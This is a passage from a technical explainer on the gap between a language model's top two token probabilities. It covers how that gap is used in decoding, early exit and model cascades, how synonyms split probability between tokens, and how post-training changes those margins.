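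In the tests, the MARS rule sped up generation with a small loss in quality. Song and colleagues compared it with EAGLE-3, a leading form of speculative decoding, using the same draft models. With Llama 3.1 70B, MARS was 4.76 times as fast as ordinary decoding, and EAGLE-3 was 4.40 times as fast. With the older Vicuna-13B, MARS was 3.74 times as fast and EAGLE-3 was 3.12 times as fast. Under greedy decoding, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K was 96.7% without speculation, 95.9% with EAGLE-3 and 95.0% with MARS, while its score on a programming test rose slightly. Lowering the cut-off reduced quality further. On Chinese-to-English translation, Qwen3-32B scored 30.0 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, compared with 29.8 at a cut-off of 0.9 and 26.3 at 0.84.

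These averages don't show how often the accepted runner-up meant the same as the top token. The rule doesn't test for meaning, and Song and colleagues place decisions about meaning outside the method's scope. If the large model gave nearly equal logits to "Royalists" and "Parliamentarians", the program would accept whichever the small model had drafted.

### Deciding which blank to fill

Most language models generate text from left to right. A masked diffusion model starts with blanks, predicts a token for every blank at once, fills in some of them, and predicts the rest again using the new tokens. It can fill the blanks in any order, so the program needs a rule for choosing which to fill next. A rule based on the margin chooses the position, and the token is chosen in a separate step.

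*Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* (Kim, Shah et al., 2025) compares filling in blanks in random order with two rules based on confidence. One rule starts with the blanks whose top candidate has the highest probability, and the other starts with those that have the widest gap in probability between the top two candidates. The paper tests them on Sudoku and on Zebra puzzles, in which clues determine, for instance, who lives in which house.

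| Order of filling | Sudoku | Harder Sudoku | Zebra puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.9% | 3.6% | 76.9% |
| Highest maximum probability first | 18.5% | 9.4% | 98.5% |
| Widest probability gap first | 89.5% | 49.9% | 98.3% |

The Sudoku result is the most striking evidence for the gap in any of these uses, but it is hard to explain. Kim and colleagues say that maximum probability misleads when two digits have high, almost equal probabilities. Suppose one cell has two digits at 0.48 and 0.47, and another has one digit at 0.40 and the other eight at 0.075 each. Choosing by maximum probability would fill the first cell first, while choosing by the gap would start with the second. If the probabilities were accurate, the first choice would be right more often, 48% of the time against 40%, so the gap's advantage must come from something else. The network's probabilities may be wrong in a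 way that the gap partly corrects, or a mistake in a cell with two strong candidates may do more harm to the cells that follow. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

The advantage also depends on the puzzles. Kim and colleagues mention earlier work in which a model of the same size, using maximum probability, solved every puzzle in another Sudoku set. They infer that those puzzles were easier. The two rules did equally well on Zebra puzzles.

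Sudoku digits have no synonyms, so when two digits tie for a blank, at most one can be correct. In ordinary text, the same rule would also postpone a blank where two synonyms fit equally well. The delay does little harm because the program eventually fills every blank.

Filling a blank too soon is a worse problem. In *When Confidence Misleads*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, letting it fill any blank in the response at any time. On GSM8K it scored 47.2% when the program chose blanks at random, 14.9% when it chose them by maximum probability and 14.8% when it chose them by the gap. The model gave a very high probability to an end-of-text token at the last positions, so the program filled those first and left little or no room for an answer. The gap was wide at those positions even though the model had not yet written the text that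 should determine which token belongs there.

To fix this, Park and colleagues place a short phrase such as "The answer is" near the end before generation starts, and lower the confidence scores of nearby blanks until more of the text is in place. This raised the GSM8K score to 76.9%. *Adaptive Order Policies for Masked Diffusion* (2026) instead trains a small auxiliary network to learn the order in which to fill positions, and reports better results than the common confidence rules on logic tasks.

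### Stopping partway through the network

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers and normally computes logits only after the last one. With early exit, the program also computes logits at intermediate layers and stops as soon as the prediction looks settled. In *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (2022), Schuster, Fisch and colleagues used the difference between the top two probabilities as one of three confidence measures. If the gap at a layer reaches a threshold, the program outputs the top token and skips the remaining layers.

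A model can use the gap between its top two tokens to decide when to skip its remaining layers. A small gap means that later layers might still change the choice, so the model keeps going. The aim is to match the full model's choice, whether or not that choice is right. With an eight-layer model and a fairly loose tolerance, the gap rule used an average of 2.6 layers per token when summarising news articles, and ran 2.6 times as fast as the full model. It needed fewer layers than two other measures in nearly every setting. Computing probabilities over the whole vocabulary at each layer roughly doubled the total arithmetic for summaries, but the program still finished sooner because much of that arithmetic can run in parallel.

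Schuster and colleagues recognised that a different token need not change what a text means. For example, "the concert was wonderful and long" means the same as "the concert was long and wonderful", even though "wonderful" and "long" are not synonyms. They still trained the intermediate layers to match the full model token by token, because that was simpler. But they set the exit threshold by comparing complete outputs, choosing the lowest value for which a statistical test guaranteed, with 95% confidence, that the average difference stayed within a chosen limit. This makes up for some of the false alarms at single tokens, since a threshold can pass the test even if many tokens differ.

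*FlexEE* (Xie, Li and Kang, 2026) describes a recent early-exit method for machines that can't hold a whole model in fast memory. A token exits only if both its top probability and the gap between its top two probabilities pass thresholds set separately for each layer. Xie and colleagues chose thresholds at which at least 99% of exits matched the final layer on a calibration set. The two conditions overlap heavily when the thresholds are high, because a top probability of 0.95 guarantees a gap of at least 0.90. They also found the raw top logit unstable across layers and models, which is a further reason to be wary of a rule like MARS's that scales with it.

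On Llama 2 7B, FlexEE used about 23 of 32 layers on average. It ran up to 1.27 times as fast with the whole model in fast memory and 3.16 times as fast with half of it outside fast memory. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 43.1% to 42.9%. *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference with Self-Supervised Early Exits* (2024) compared the gap with maximum probability and entropy as signals for exiting early, and found that entropy most reliably separated correct from incorrect early predictions.

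Newer models gain less from early exit. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, gave the early-exit program an unrealistic advantage by supplying the similarity between each layer's output and the last layer's. When allowed to lose about five points of accuracy on MMLU, the program could skip 4.7% of the layers in Llama 2 7B but only 0.2% in Llama 3 8B. OpenAI's open-weight 20-billion-parameter model was an exception at 7.3%. FlexEE skipped far more because it starts from models trained to make good predictions at intermediate layers.

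### Handing hard questions to a larger model

A model cascade applies the same idea to whole models. The program first runs the model that needs the least compute, then uses what *Language Model Cascades* (2024) calls a deferral rule to decide whether to keep the answer or run the next model up. The margin served this purpose before language models were common. *Designing Adaptive Neural Networks for Energy-Constrained Image Classification* (2018) defines a "score margin" as the difference between a network's two largest outputs and compares it with a threshold to decide whether to run a second network on the image.

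*Doing More with Less* (2025), a survey of such systems, describes how Ramírez and colleagues adapted the rule to language models in 2024. They measure the gap between the top two probabilities at the first token of the small model's response, so the program can decide whether to call the larger model before the small model has written the rest. In the survey's description, the program calls the larger model when the gap is above the threshold. This looks like a mistake, because it would send the larger model the questions on which the small model is most confident. The method beat several trained routers on every pair of models tested. But it depends on the first token carrying the answer, because a tie between two equally suitable opening words also sends the question to the larger model.

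Restricting the form of the answer avoids that problem. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* ranks multiple-choice questions by its label-only gap and sends those with the smallest gaps to the larger model first. *UCCI* (2026) uses the margin when a model extracts facts into JSON, a data format with fixed field names and punctuation, and finds that it balances cost and accuracy better than entropy or maximum probability. Its explanation is that a few tokens decide whether a record is right, and that the top two candidates reflect the uncertainty at those tokens better than the whole vocabulary does. The fixed format probably also helps, because it leaves the model few ways to phrase the same record.

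The gap has less support from theory. A token-level cascade can switch models at every token. *Faster Cascades via Speculative Decoding* (2024) recommends basing the switch on maximum probability if the aim is to get individual tokens right, and on entropy if it is to minimise cross-entropy.

### A warning or a free choice

Except in MARS, a near tie between the top two tokens triggers extra caution. If the tokens are synonyms, that caution is unnecessary, and how much harm it does depends on the use.

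| Use | What a near tie leads to | Cost if the tokens are synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought decoding | The program prefers another response | It may discard a correct answer |
| Learning from self-feedback | Training favours other responses | The model may learn to avoid a correct answer |
| MARS | The program accepts the runner-up | None |
| Diffusion decoding | The program fills the blank later | A short delay |
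| Early exit | The program runs more layers | Wasted computation |
| Model cascade | The program calls a larger model | An unnecessary charge |

The two readings are compatible because they concern different questions. MARS depends on whether the top token is better than the runner-up. If the probabilities are accurate, switching to a rival answer lowers the chance of being right by only p₁ − p₂, and switching to a synonym doesn't lower it at all. A true near tie therefore justifies the switch in either case, as long as the choice doesn't change the course of the rest of the text.

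Whether the top token is good enough for a cascade to keep depends heavily on what the runner-up means. If "Royalists" and "Parliamentarians" nearly tie, a program could reasonably accept either name from the draft and still send the question to a larger model. If "Royalists" and "Cavaliers" nearly tie and together have almost all the probability, the larger model is unnecessary.

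## When near-equal tokens mean the same thing, and when they only look alike

In the Civil War examples, a tie between two wordings and a tie between two rival answers had the same probabilities. Adding up the probabilities of tokens with the same meaning separates the two cases.

### Two cases with the same numbers

Suppose a model is completing two sentences, "John Logie Baird is famous for inventing the" and "The Titanic sank in". The probabilities below are invented. For simplicity, each word or year is a single token, and all the remaining tokens count as one candidate.

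| Probability | Baird's invention | Year the Titanic sank |
|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | television | 1912 |
| 0.42 | TV | 1913 |
| 0.10 | radio | 1911 |
| 0.04 | other | other |

In both cases the probability gap is 0.02 and the logit margin is log(0.44 ÷ 0.42), or 0.05. The four terms of the token entropy are 0.36, 0.36, 0.23 and 0.13, which add up to 1.08 nats.

"Television" and "TV" name the same invention here, so they form a meaning class, a set of tokens that say the same thing in the given context. The probability of a class is the sum of its members' probabilities, in this case 0.86. The meaning-level margin compares classes just as the logit margin compares tokens:

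meaning-level margin = log(probability of the top class ÷ probability of the runner-up class)

For Baird's invention, this is log(0.86 ÷ 0.10), or 2.15. The three years for the Titanic are different answers, so there is nothing to merge and the numbers don't change.

| Measure | Tokens, both cases | Meanings, Baird | Meanings, Titanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
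| Probability gap | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| Margin (log terms) | 0.05 | 2.15 | 0.05 |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.08 | 0.49 | 1.08 |

If the probabilities are accurate, the model's preferred answer is right 86% of the time for Baird and 44% of the time for the Titanic. Any score computed from the token probabilities alone is the same for both. Changing the temperature or fitting a calibration curve can't separate the two scores, because either step moves both by the same amount.

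Entropy therefore shares the margin's fault, and for entropy the size of the error has an exact expression:

token entropy = entropy over meaning classes + average entropy of the wording within a class

The average weights each class by its probability. In Baird's case, the choice between "television" and "TV" is almost even, with an entropy of 0.693 nats, and it arises 86% of the time. Wording therefore contributes 0.596 of the total 1.085 nats, or more than half. In the Titanic's case, it contributes nothing. The wording term can't be negative, so token entropy is never lower than the entropy over meanings, but you need to know the classes to work out how much to subtract.

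### When the leading token has the losing meaning

Merging tokens that mean the same thing always lowers entropy or leaves it unchanged, but it can either widen or narrow the margin. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.20, and the last two are synonyms, merging them cuts the margin from 0.92 to 0.22. Merging can also change which answer is most probable.

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) discusses a quiz question that asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water. Suppose a model gives "puddle" a probability of 0.40, "bath" 0.30, "bathtub" 0.25 and everything else 0.05. "Puddle" is the top token, with a logit margin of 0.29. But "bath" and "bathtub" mean the same thing here, and their combined probability of 0.55 puts that answer ahead of "puddle" by a log-probability margin of 0.32. Greedy decoding would choose "puddle" every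 time, while sampling at a temperature of 1 would produce "bath" or "bathtub" 55% of the time. *What Makes the Preferred Thinking Direction for LLMs in Multiple-choice Questions?* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a model asked who barks gives "cat" 0.4, "dog" 0.3 and "puppy" 0.3, so "cat" leads even though the two words for a dog total 0.6.

Even when the margin is wide, the top token may not give the most probable answer. In the flat distribution with one token at 0.20 and eighty at 0.01 each, the margin is 3.0. If 21 of those eighty tokens were different ways of giving the same answer, that answer would have a probability of 0.21, higher than the top token's.

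### Kinds of near tie

In *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024) studied false claims in biographies written by language models. They distinguish uncertainty about which claim to make next, which words to use for it, and the claim itself, and argue that only the last matters for fact-checking. Near ties come from all three kinds of uncertainty, some of which need dividing further.

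| Source of the tie | Example | Do the tokens give the same answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling, case or spacing | "Paris" and "PARIS" | Nearly always |
| Synonyms | "television" and "TV" | Yes, unless the question turns on the difference |
| Openings of a sentence | "Paris is the capital" and "France's capital is" | It depends on what follows |
| Order of facts | "sank in 1912" and "sank in April" | No, but both are right |
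| Many right answers | The numbers on a die | No, but all are right |
| Rival answers | "1912" and "1913" | No, and at most one is right |

Variants in spelling and spacing are the easiest to merge. Many vocabularies have separate tokens for a word with a capital letter, without one, and with a space in front. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) mentions "Paris" and "PARIS" as variants that divide the probability of one answer, and keeps its prompt format consistent to avoid this. A program could also convert every token to lower case, strip the spaces and add up the probabilities of tokens that then match. But this would also merge different words, such as "Polish" and "polish" or "US" and "us".

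The gap also depends on how the vocabulary splits words into tokens. Liang and colleagues describe a single token as "too fine to carry a meaning". If the vocabulary splits the Titanic's year into "191" and a final digit, "191" gets a probability of 0.96 and the near-tie moves to the next position, where the margin between "2" and "3" is again 0.05. A score taken at the first token would miss this uncertainty. Tokenization can also merge two words by accident, as in the bath example. If the vocabulary splits "bathtub" into "bath" and "tub", the token "bath" gets the full 0.55 and leads "puddle" from the start.

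*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the certainty of different types of tokens in five models' reasoning on mathematics and science questions. It used four certainty measures, including the gap between the logits of the first and twentieth candidates. In every model and on every measure, digits, mathematical symbols and punctuation scored higher on average than word-like tokens, and later pieces of a word scored higher than the first piece. Later pieces plausibly score higher because the first piece settles which word the model is writing and the rest only completes it. Words may also score lower than digits because they have more substitutes, though the study didn't test this. Whatever the reasons, an answer can appear more certain on average because it contains more numbers or longer words.

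One word can imply another without the reverse being true, even when the two seem interchangeable. Fadeeva and colleagues give "art" and "painting" as two ways to state what somebody studied. A person who studied painting studied art, but a person who studied art may have studied sculpture. So if the model wrote "art", the runner-up "painting" supports the claim, but if it wrote "painting", the runner-up "art" does not fully support it.

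Equivalence is harder to recognize when sentences open differently, because the tied tokens may not resemble each other at all. *Semantic uncertainty in advanced decoding methods for LLM generation* (2025) gives the example of "Paris is the capital of France" and "France's capital is Paris". The complete sentences mean the same thing, even though their first tokens, "Paris" and "France", are not synonyms.

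Models that reason at length produce many ties of this sort. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) sorted the most frequent low-probability tokens in such reasoning into two groups: largely interchangeable words, such as "Okay", "Alright" and "Just", and words that express confusion, such as "messed" and "misunderstood". The two groups have low probabilities for different reasons, but the paper's confidence signal, which uses the least probable 10% of tokens, includes both.

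Two near-equal opening or connecting words can be interchangeable in style and still lead to different answers. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found that the tokens with the highest entropy in written reasoning tend to join one step to the next, and calls them "forking tokens" because they often lead to different lines of reasoning. In Wang and Zhou's question about the price of glasses, the opening token determined whether the model worked through the sum or guessed.

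Two tokens can be nearly tied because the model could state either of two compatible facts first. After "The Titanic sank in", a well-informed model might find "1912" and "April" equally likely. These tokens shouldn't be merged, since they state different facts, but neither should count as evidence against the other, since both facts can be true.

### Tasks with many right answers

Like the request to name a faction in the Civil War, a request to roll a die has several right answers. If a model imitated a fair die perfectly, the margin would be zero and the entropy would be log 6, or 1.79 nats. (This equals 2.58 bits, the unit for logarithms to base 2.)

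In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) tested whether models behave this way. They gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat ten prompts, such as rolling a die, flipping a coin, drawing a bingo ball and picking a Shakespeare play. Each prompt had a plain version and a version that specified a fair or random choice. They ran each version five times per model.

Every answer was valid, but the probabilities were far from those of a random draw. Both models rolled a 4 in all ten attempts. GPT-4.1 gave "4" a probability of 0.96, and still gave it 0.92 when the prompt called the die fair. At 0.96, the second most likely token has a probability of at most 0.04, so the gap between the top two logits was at least 3.2, compared with zero for a fair die. The entropy was 0.28 bits, compared with 2.58 for a fair die. Both models also chose heads every time, with a probability above 0.99.

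DeepSeek-Chat's result for the die is harder to interpret. Its average probability for "4" with the plain prompt was only 0.3, and at that rate five fours in a row would happen about once in 400 attempts. The reported probability may therefore differ from the model's true chance of answering "4".

For the bingo draw, GPT-4.1 gave its answers an average probability of only 0.09 because it spread its choices over many balls. A program that treats low confidence as a warning would flag the bingo draw but not the die roll. Both answers are valid, but if the user needs a random result, the program should flag the die roll instead.

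The study covers two models and a small number of runs, and it shows only that having many right answers doesn't guarantee a near tie. The model can strongly favour one answer when nothing in the question justifies it. When a near tie does occur on such a task, the program shouldn't merge the tied answers, just as it shouldn't merge the two Civil War factions. It would need to recognise from the request that either answer is acceptable.

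### Similar meaning and the same meaning

Two tokens shouldn't be merged just because they are closely related, since the most closely related tokens are often competing answers. The years 1912 and 1913 are alike in nearly every way, but they are different answers to a question about a date. The same applies to "Paris" and "Madrid" when the question is about a city, and to antonyms such as "increase" and "decrease". Models also tend to give related words similar scores, so such pairs are likely to appear together at the top.

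In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) measured how well common tools make this distinction, averaging scores over 1,000 pairs of answers in each test.

Two of the tests used cosine similarity, which compares the vectors that represent two texts and is 1 when they point in the same direction. When the researchers changed only the key fact in a correct answer, a general-purpose text encoder still gave the two versions an average similarity of 0.91. For contradictory pairs with a shared ending, such as "Paris is the capital." and "Madrid is the capital.", the language model's hidden states had a similarity of 0.87.

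A natural language inference model, which judges whether one text implies or contradicts another, made the opposite error. It would separate answers that agree, rather than merge answers that contradict each other. Its average score was only 0.29 for pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris.", and 0.27 when one text was a full sentence and the other was only the name. These scores aren't directly comparable with the 0.91, which came from a different tool with a different scale.

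Grouping tokens by similarity also has a logical problem, because similarity, unlike sameness of meaning, isn't transitive. If A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C, but A can be similar to B, and B to C, without A being similar to C. A program that merged any two years that were close enough would merge 1911 with 1912, then 1912 with 1913, and eventually put the whole century in one class.

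Whether two answers are equivalent also depends on the question, so no fixed list of synonyms can define the classes of equivalent answers. Hoche and colleagues require any good comparison tool to take the question into account. "Dog" and "puppy" are equivalent answers to "Who barks?" but not to "What is a young dog called?" Holtzman and colleagues treat "it was 3 AM" and "it was 3:30AM" as two versions of the same explanation for why a bar closed. GPT-3 assigned these phrases log-probabilities of about −16 and −20, which makes the first roughly 55 times as likely. If the question were exactly when the bar closed, they would be different answers.

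Giving the comparison tool more context can make its scores less useful. Fadeeva and colleagues used an inference model to compare each alternative word with the word the language model had written, and tested how well the resulting scores identified false claims. The AUROC was 0.64 when the inference model read the two words alone, and 0.66 when it read only the part of the sentence that belonged to the claim in question. It fell to 0.59 when the model read the whole sentence up to that word, because the long shared text led it to label too many alternatives as equivalent. The margin of error was about 0.03, which is too large to separate the first two results, but the drop with the full sentence looks real.

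### Surface form competition

The first detailed studies of how synonyms split probability were of multiple-choice tests. These tests often compute the probability of each listed answer as a continuation of the question and pick the highest. Holtzman and colleagues argued that this underestimates models, because the listed answer shares its probability with other strings that mean the same thing, an effect they called surface form competition. In one question, about submerging oneself in water, the listed answer is the unusual phrase "whirlpool bath", and much of the probability for the right idea goes to "bathtub". In another, about the most populous country in North America, GPT-3 correctly gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but gives "Canada" the higher probability if the first option is written "U.S. of A."

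Their remedy divides each answer's probability after the question by its probability after a short neutral phrase such as "the answer is:". Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.02 after the question and 0.0001 after the neutral phrase, while "puddle" has 0.03 and 0.001. "Puddle" is more probable after the question, but its ratio is 30 and that of "whirlpool bath" is 200, so the remedy selects "whirlpool bath". With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA. It lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3% on ARC-Easy, another science set.

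These gains don't prove that competition between synonyms was the cause, because the division also corrects for a general preference for common phrases. Holtzman and colleagues therefore designed a test in which different wordings can't compete, because the model scores only one string. They took questions about causes and effects, such as whether a bar closed because it was crowded or because it was 3 AM, and reversed them so that the model scored the same sentence, "the bar closed", after each of the two causes.

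If competition had been lowering accuracy, plain probability should have scored higher on the reversed questions. It scored higher for four of the eight model sizes, the same for one and lower for three. For the largest model, accuracy fell from 85.2% to 83.6%. Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition is the main reason plain probability does badly, but these results are too mixed to establish that. The reversed sentences were probably less natural, which may have hidden some of the benefit.

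### When competition cannot change the prediction

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, replaced this indirect evidence with a quantity that can be bounded. Each option has a meaning class containing the option itself and all its synonyms. The amount of surface form competition is the probability that falls on the synonyms:

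competition = Σ (probability of the class − probability of the listed option), summed over the options

Nobody can list every synonym, so nobody can compute this directly. But the synonyms aren't among the options, so the total can't exceed the probability that lies outside the options. This gives a simple test. Competition cannot change the prediction if

1 − (total probability of the options) < (probability of the top option) − (probability of the second option)

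In their example, "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for everything else. Even if all of that 0.10 went to synonyms of "puddle", the total for that meaning would be only 0.45. If the two probabilities were 0.48 and 0.42 instead, the remaining 0.10 would exceed the gap of 0.06, and synonyms could raise the total for "puddle" to 0.52 and change the answer.

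Wiegreffe and colleagues applied the test to six models with three kinds of prompt: the question alone, the question with the options written out, and the question with lettered options, where the model had to give only the letter. The figures below are for MMLU questions, which have four options each, with one solved example in the prompt. OPT 30B was trained only to predict the next token, while OpenAI's text-davinci-003 was also trained to follow instructions.

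| Model and prompt | Questions where competition cannot matter | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B, question only | 0.9% | 33.9% |
| OPT 30B, options written out | 37.5% | 30.8% |
| OPT 30B, lettered options | 78.3% | 27.3% |
| text-davinci-003, question only | 3.8% | 47.5% |
| text-davinci-003, options written out | 94.6% | 64.4% |
| text-davinci-003, lettered options | 100.0% | 65.3% |

Once the model could see the options, it put most of its probability on them, so competition could rarely affect the result. With lettered options and one solved example, text-davinci-003 passed the test on every question. But OPT 30B became less accurate as the threat from competition fell, and ended up barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so most of its errors must have had some other cause. The remedy, dividing by a neutral probability, also became harmful for the stronger model, cutting its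 accuracy with lettered options from 65.3% to 52.9%.

Competition could have changed the answer for over 96% of questions in the question-only prompts. This is an upper limit, because the test can't show how often it did. Newer work suggests that wording still matters when a test scores the text of each option. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained two English models on the same documents, but translated one model's set into Spanish and back first. On ARC-Easy, the model trained on the original wording scored 72.3% and the other 70.0%. When the researchers scored each option by the most probable of up to six wordings, the difference shrank to 0.1 points. They report similar sensitivity to wording in open models with 70 and 120 billion parameters.

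Some of their other figures exaggerate the effect, because an option with extra wordings gets the best of six scores, which can't be lower than its original score. Rewording only the correct answers raised a small model's accuracy on ARC-Easy by about 8 points, and rewording only the wrong ones lowered it by about 12. When every option got extra wordings, the small English model's accuracy fell by less than 2 points.

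Scoring a meaning by its most probable wording can give a different result from adding up the probabilities of all its wordings. In the example with "puddle" at 0.40, "bath" at 0.30 and "bathtub" at 0.25, "puddle" ranks first by the maximum, but the bath meaning ranks first by the sum, at 0.55. Janeiro and colleagues prefer the maximum because they want to know whether a model recognises a fact in any wording. Finding the answer the model is most likely to give requires the sum.

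### A guarantee for free text

In free text there is no list of options, so the multiple-choice test doesn't apply directly. A similar argument still gives a guarantee from the top token's probability, p₁. The top token's class contains at least that token, so its probability is at least p₁. All the other classes together have at most 1 − p₁, so the strongest of them can't have more than that. The lead of the top token's class is therefore at least

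p₁ − (1 − p₁) = 2p₁ − 1

If p₁ is above 0.5, the top token's meaning has a positive lead however one groups the other tokens by meaning. A top probability of 0.60 guarantees a lead of at least 0.20, and 0.90 guarantees at least 0.80. In log terms, the meaning-level margin is at least log(p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)), or 0.41 and 2.20 in these cases. The gap between the top two tokens has the same minimum.

When p₁ is 0.5 or lower, the top token's meaning is not guaranteed to lead, because a single rival meaning could hold all the remaining probability. Near ties almost always fall in this range. With a logit margin of 0.05, the top token's probability is at most about 0.512, so the guaranteed lead is at most about 0.025. The guarantee is therefore useful mainly when one token is far ahead, and interpreting a near tie requires examining the tokens.

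A program can avoid examining the whole vocabulary by grouping the leading tokens by meaning and comparing the leading class's advantage with the probability it hasn't yet assigned. If the advantage is larger, the result is settled. For Baird's invention, the class of "television" and "TV" leads "radio" by 0.76 and only 0.04 remains, so three tokens are enough. For the person in need of a bath, the lead is 0.15 and 0.05 remains, so the result is also settled. For the Titanic, "1912" leads "1913" by only 0.02 and 0.04 remains, so 1913 would move ahead if all of the remainder belonged to other ways of writing it.

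The guarantee assumes that every token belongs to one meaning, which isn't true of an opening word. A model could begin its answer to the Civil War question with "It" at a probability of 0.60 and then split its probability evenly between "was the Royalists" and "was the Parliamentarians". The calculation would show only that "It" is the most likely first word. The argument does work for complete answers, because if one answer string has a probability above 0.5, its meaning must be the most probable. But long strings rarely have a probability that high, so in practice the guarantee applies mostly to short answers.

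## Why models give similar words similar scores

Near ties between synonyms have two causes. Training pushes a model to match how often people choose each word, and the way the network's last step computes logits tends to give similar words similar scores.

### Matching people's choice of words

Suppose that in some context 52% of writers put "television" and 48% put "TV". If a model gives "television" a probability of p and "TV" the rest, its average cross-entropy loss is

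average loss = −0.52 × log p − 0.48 × log(1 − p)

The slope is zero when 0.52 ÷ p = 0.48 ÷ (1 − p), so the loss is lowest at p = 0.52, where it is 0.69. At p = 0.90 it would be 1.16, because the loss would be high each time a writer used "TV". The best possible model therefore has a logit margin of log(0.52 ÷ 0.48), or 0.08, even if it always identifies Baird's invention correctly. If writers split 90 to 10, the ideal margin is 2.20.

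The loss doesn't depend on what the words mean. If 52% of the training documents dated the sinking of the Titanic to 1912 and 48% to 1913, the ideal margin would again be 0.08.

People's wording varies a lot, even when the meaning is fixed. *What Comes Next?* (Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues, 2023) looked at English sentences that ten people had each translated into German. The translators rendered "reacted cautiously" in six different ways, while all ten samples from a translation model used the same one, "vorsichtig reagiert". In general, the models in the study varied less than people when translating or simplifying text, and more than people in dialogue and stories.

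In *Predict the Next Word*, Ilia and Aziz (2024) compared models with people on single words, which is more directly relevant to the margin. They used a dataset in which about 40 people had supplied the next word for each of 2,687 contexts. They measured the difference between two distributions as half the sum of the absolute differences in word probability, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no word in common. Two groups of people differed by 0.42 on average, partly because the groups were small. GPT-2 differed from people by 0.64, the much larger BLOOM by 0.61 and ChatGPT by 0.76. The pattern was similar after they grouped words with similar meanings, so the choice between synonyms doesn't account for all of the mismatch.

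One likely reason is that most contexts occur only once in the training data, so the model has to infer from similar contexts how often writers choose each word. Training pushes the margin toward 0.08, but a real model's margin may be larger or smaller.

### How post-training changes the margin

Before releasing a model, developers usually train it further, first with supervised fine-tuning to imitate example answers, then with preference training or reinforcement learning to make highly rated answers more probable. The second stage no longer trains the model to match how often writers choose each word, so it can widen the gap between synonyms' logits without teaching the model any facts.

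*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* gives the standard result for reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model. This 2025 paper writes τ for the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, each option's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward ÷ τ). For two wordings, it follows that

new margin = old margin + (difference in reward) ÷ τ

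If both wordings get the same reward, the margin stays at 0.08. If one gets 1.0 and the other 0.9, and τ is 0.05, the margin grows to 2.08 and the favoured wording becomes eight times as probable as the other, which makes a slight preference about style look like confidence.

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who rate answers systematically favour familiar text. If this bias adds α to the reward for each unit of log-probability under the original model, the formula multiplies every margin by 1 + α ÷ τ, as a lower temperature would. When α is three times τ, a margin of 2.20 becomes 8.80, but one of 0.08 becomes only 0.32, a split of 58 to 42, so this bias alone would leave the smallest margins fairly small.

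When two answers earn equal rewards, training preserves any existing imbalance between their probabilities, just as it preserves a tie. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) find in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that with a weak KL penalty and equal rewards, the optimal policy itself tends to concentrate probability on few answers.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how post-training affects the branching factor, which is the exponential of the average token entropy, or the effective number of choices per token. It was typically two to five times lower in models with post-training than in their base models. At the start of a response, it fell in some cases from 12 to 1.2. A branching factor of 1.2 means an average entropy of 0.18 nats. An exact tie between the top two tokens has an entropy of at least 0.69 nats,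 so at most about a quarter of those positions could be exact ties.

Yang and colleagues suggest that post-training mainly teaches a model to begin with stock words such as "Sure", after which even the base model has few likely continuations. In support, they let a small post-trained model supply a word whenever a large base model was unsure, and the branching factor (roughly, the number of likely next words) fell. Which training stage reduces it more depends on the model. On a story-writing task, supervised fine-tuning cut the branching factor of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 by 42% and preference training cut it by 21%, but for the 13-billion-parameter version the reductions were 15% and 26%.

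A model can have fewer choices per token and still vary its wording. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, generated 16 answers per prompt from successive versions of Olmo 3 7B. The average distance in meaning between answers fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the version trained to reason and 0.11 in the one trained to follow instructions, while variety in wording held steady or rose. On story prompts, the score for variety in wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the reasoning version, while the score for variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Some of that rise may be because the base model repeated itself, which would have lowered its wording score. But if this pattern holds, a near tie between the top two tokens is more likely to be a choice of wording if it remains after post-training than if it occurs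 in a base model.

The narrowing isn't inevitable. Karouzos and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model kept 93% of its variety in meaning. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models' outputs vary too much rather than too little, and that supervised fine-tuning can correct either problem. A cut-off for the margin that works on one model may therefore fail on another, or on the same model after more training.

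### Why close vectors allow a small gap

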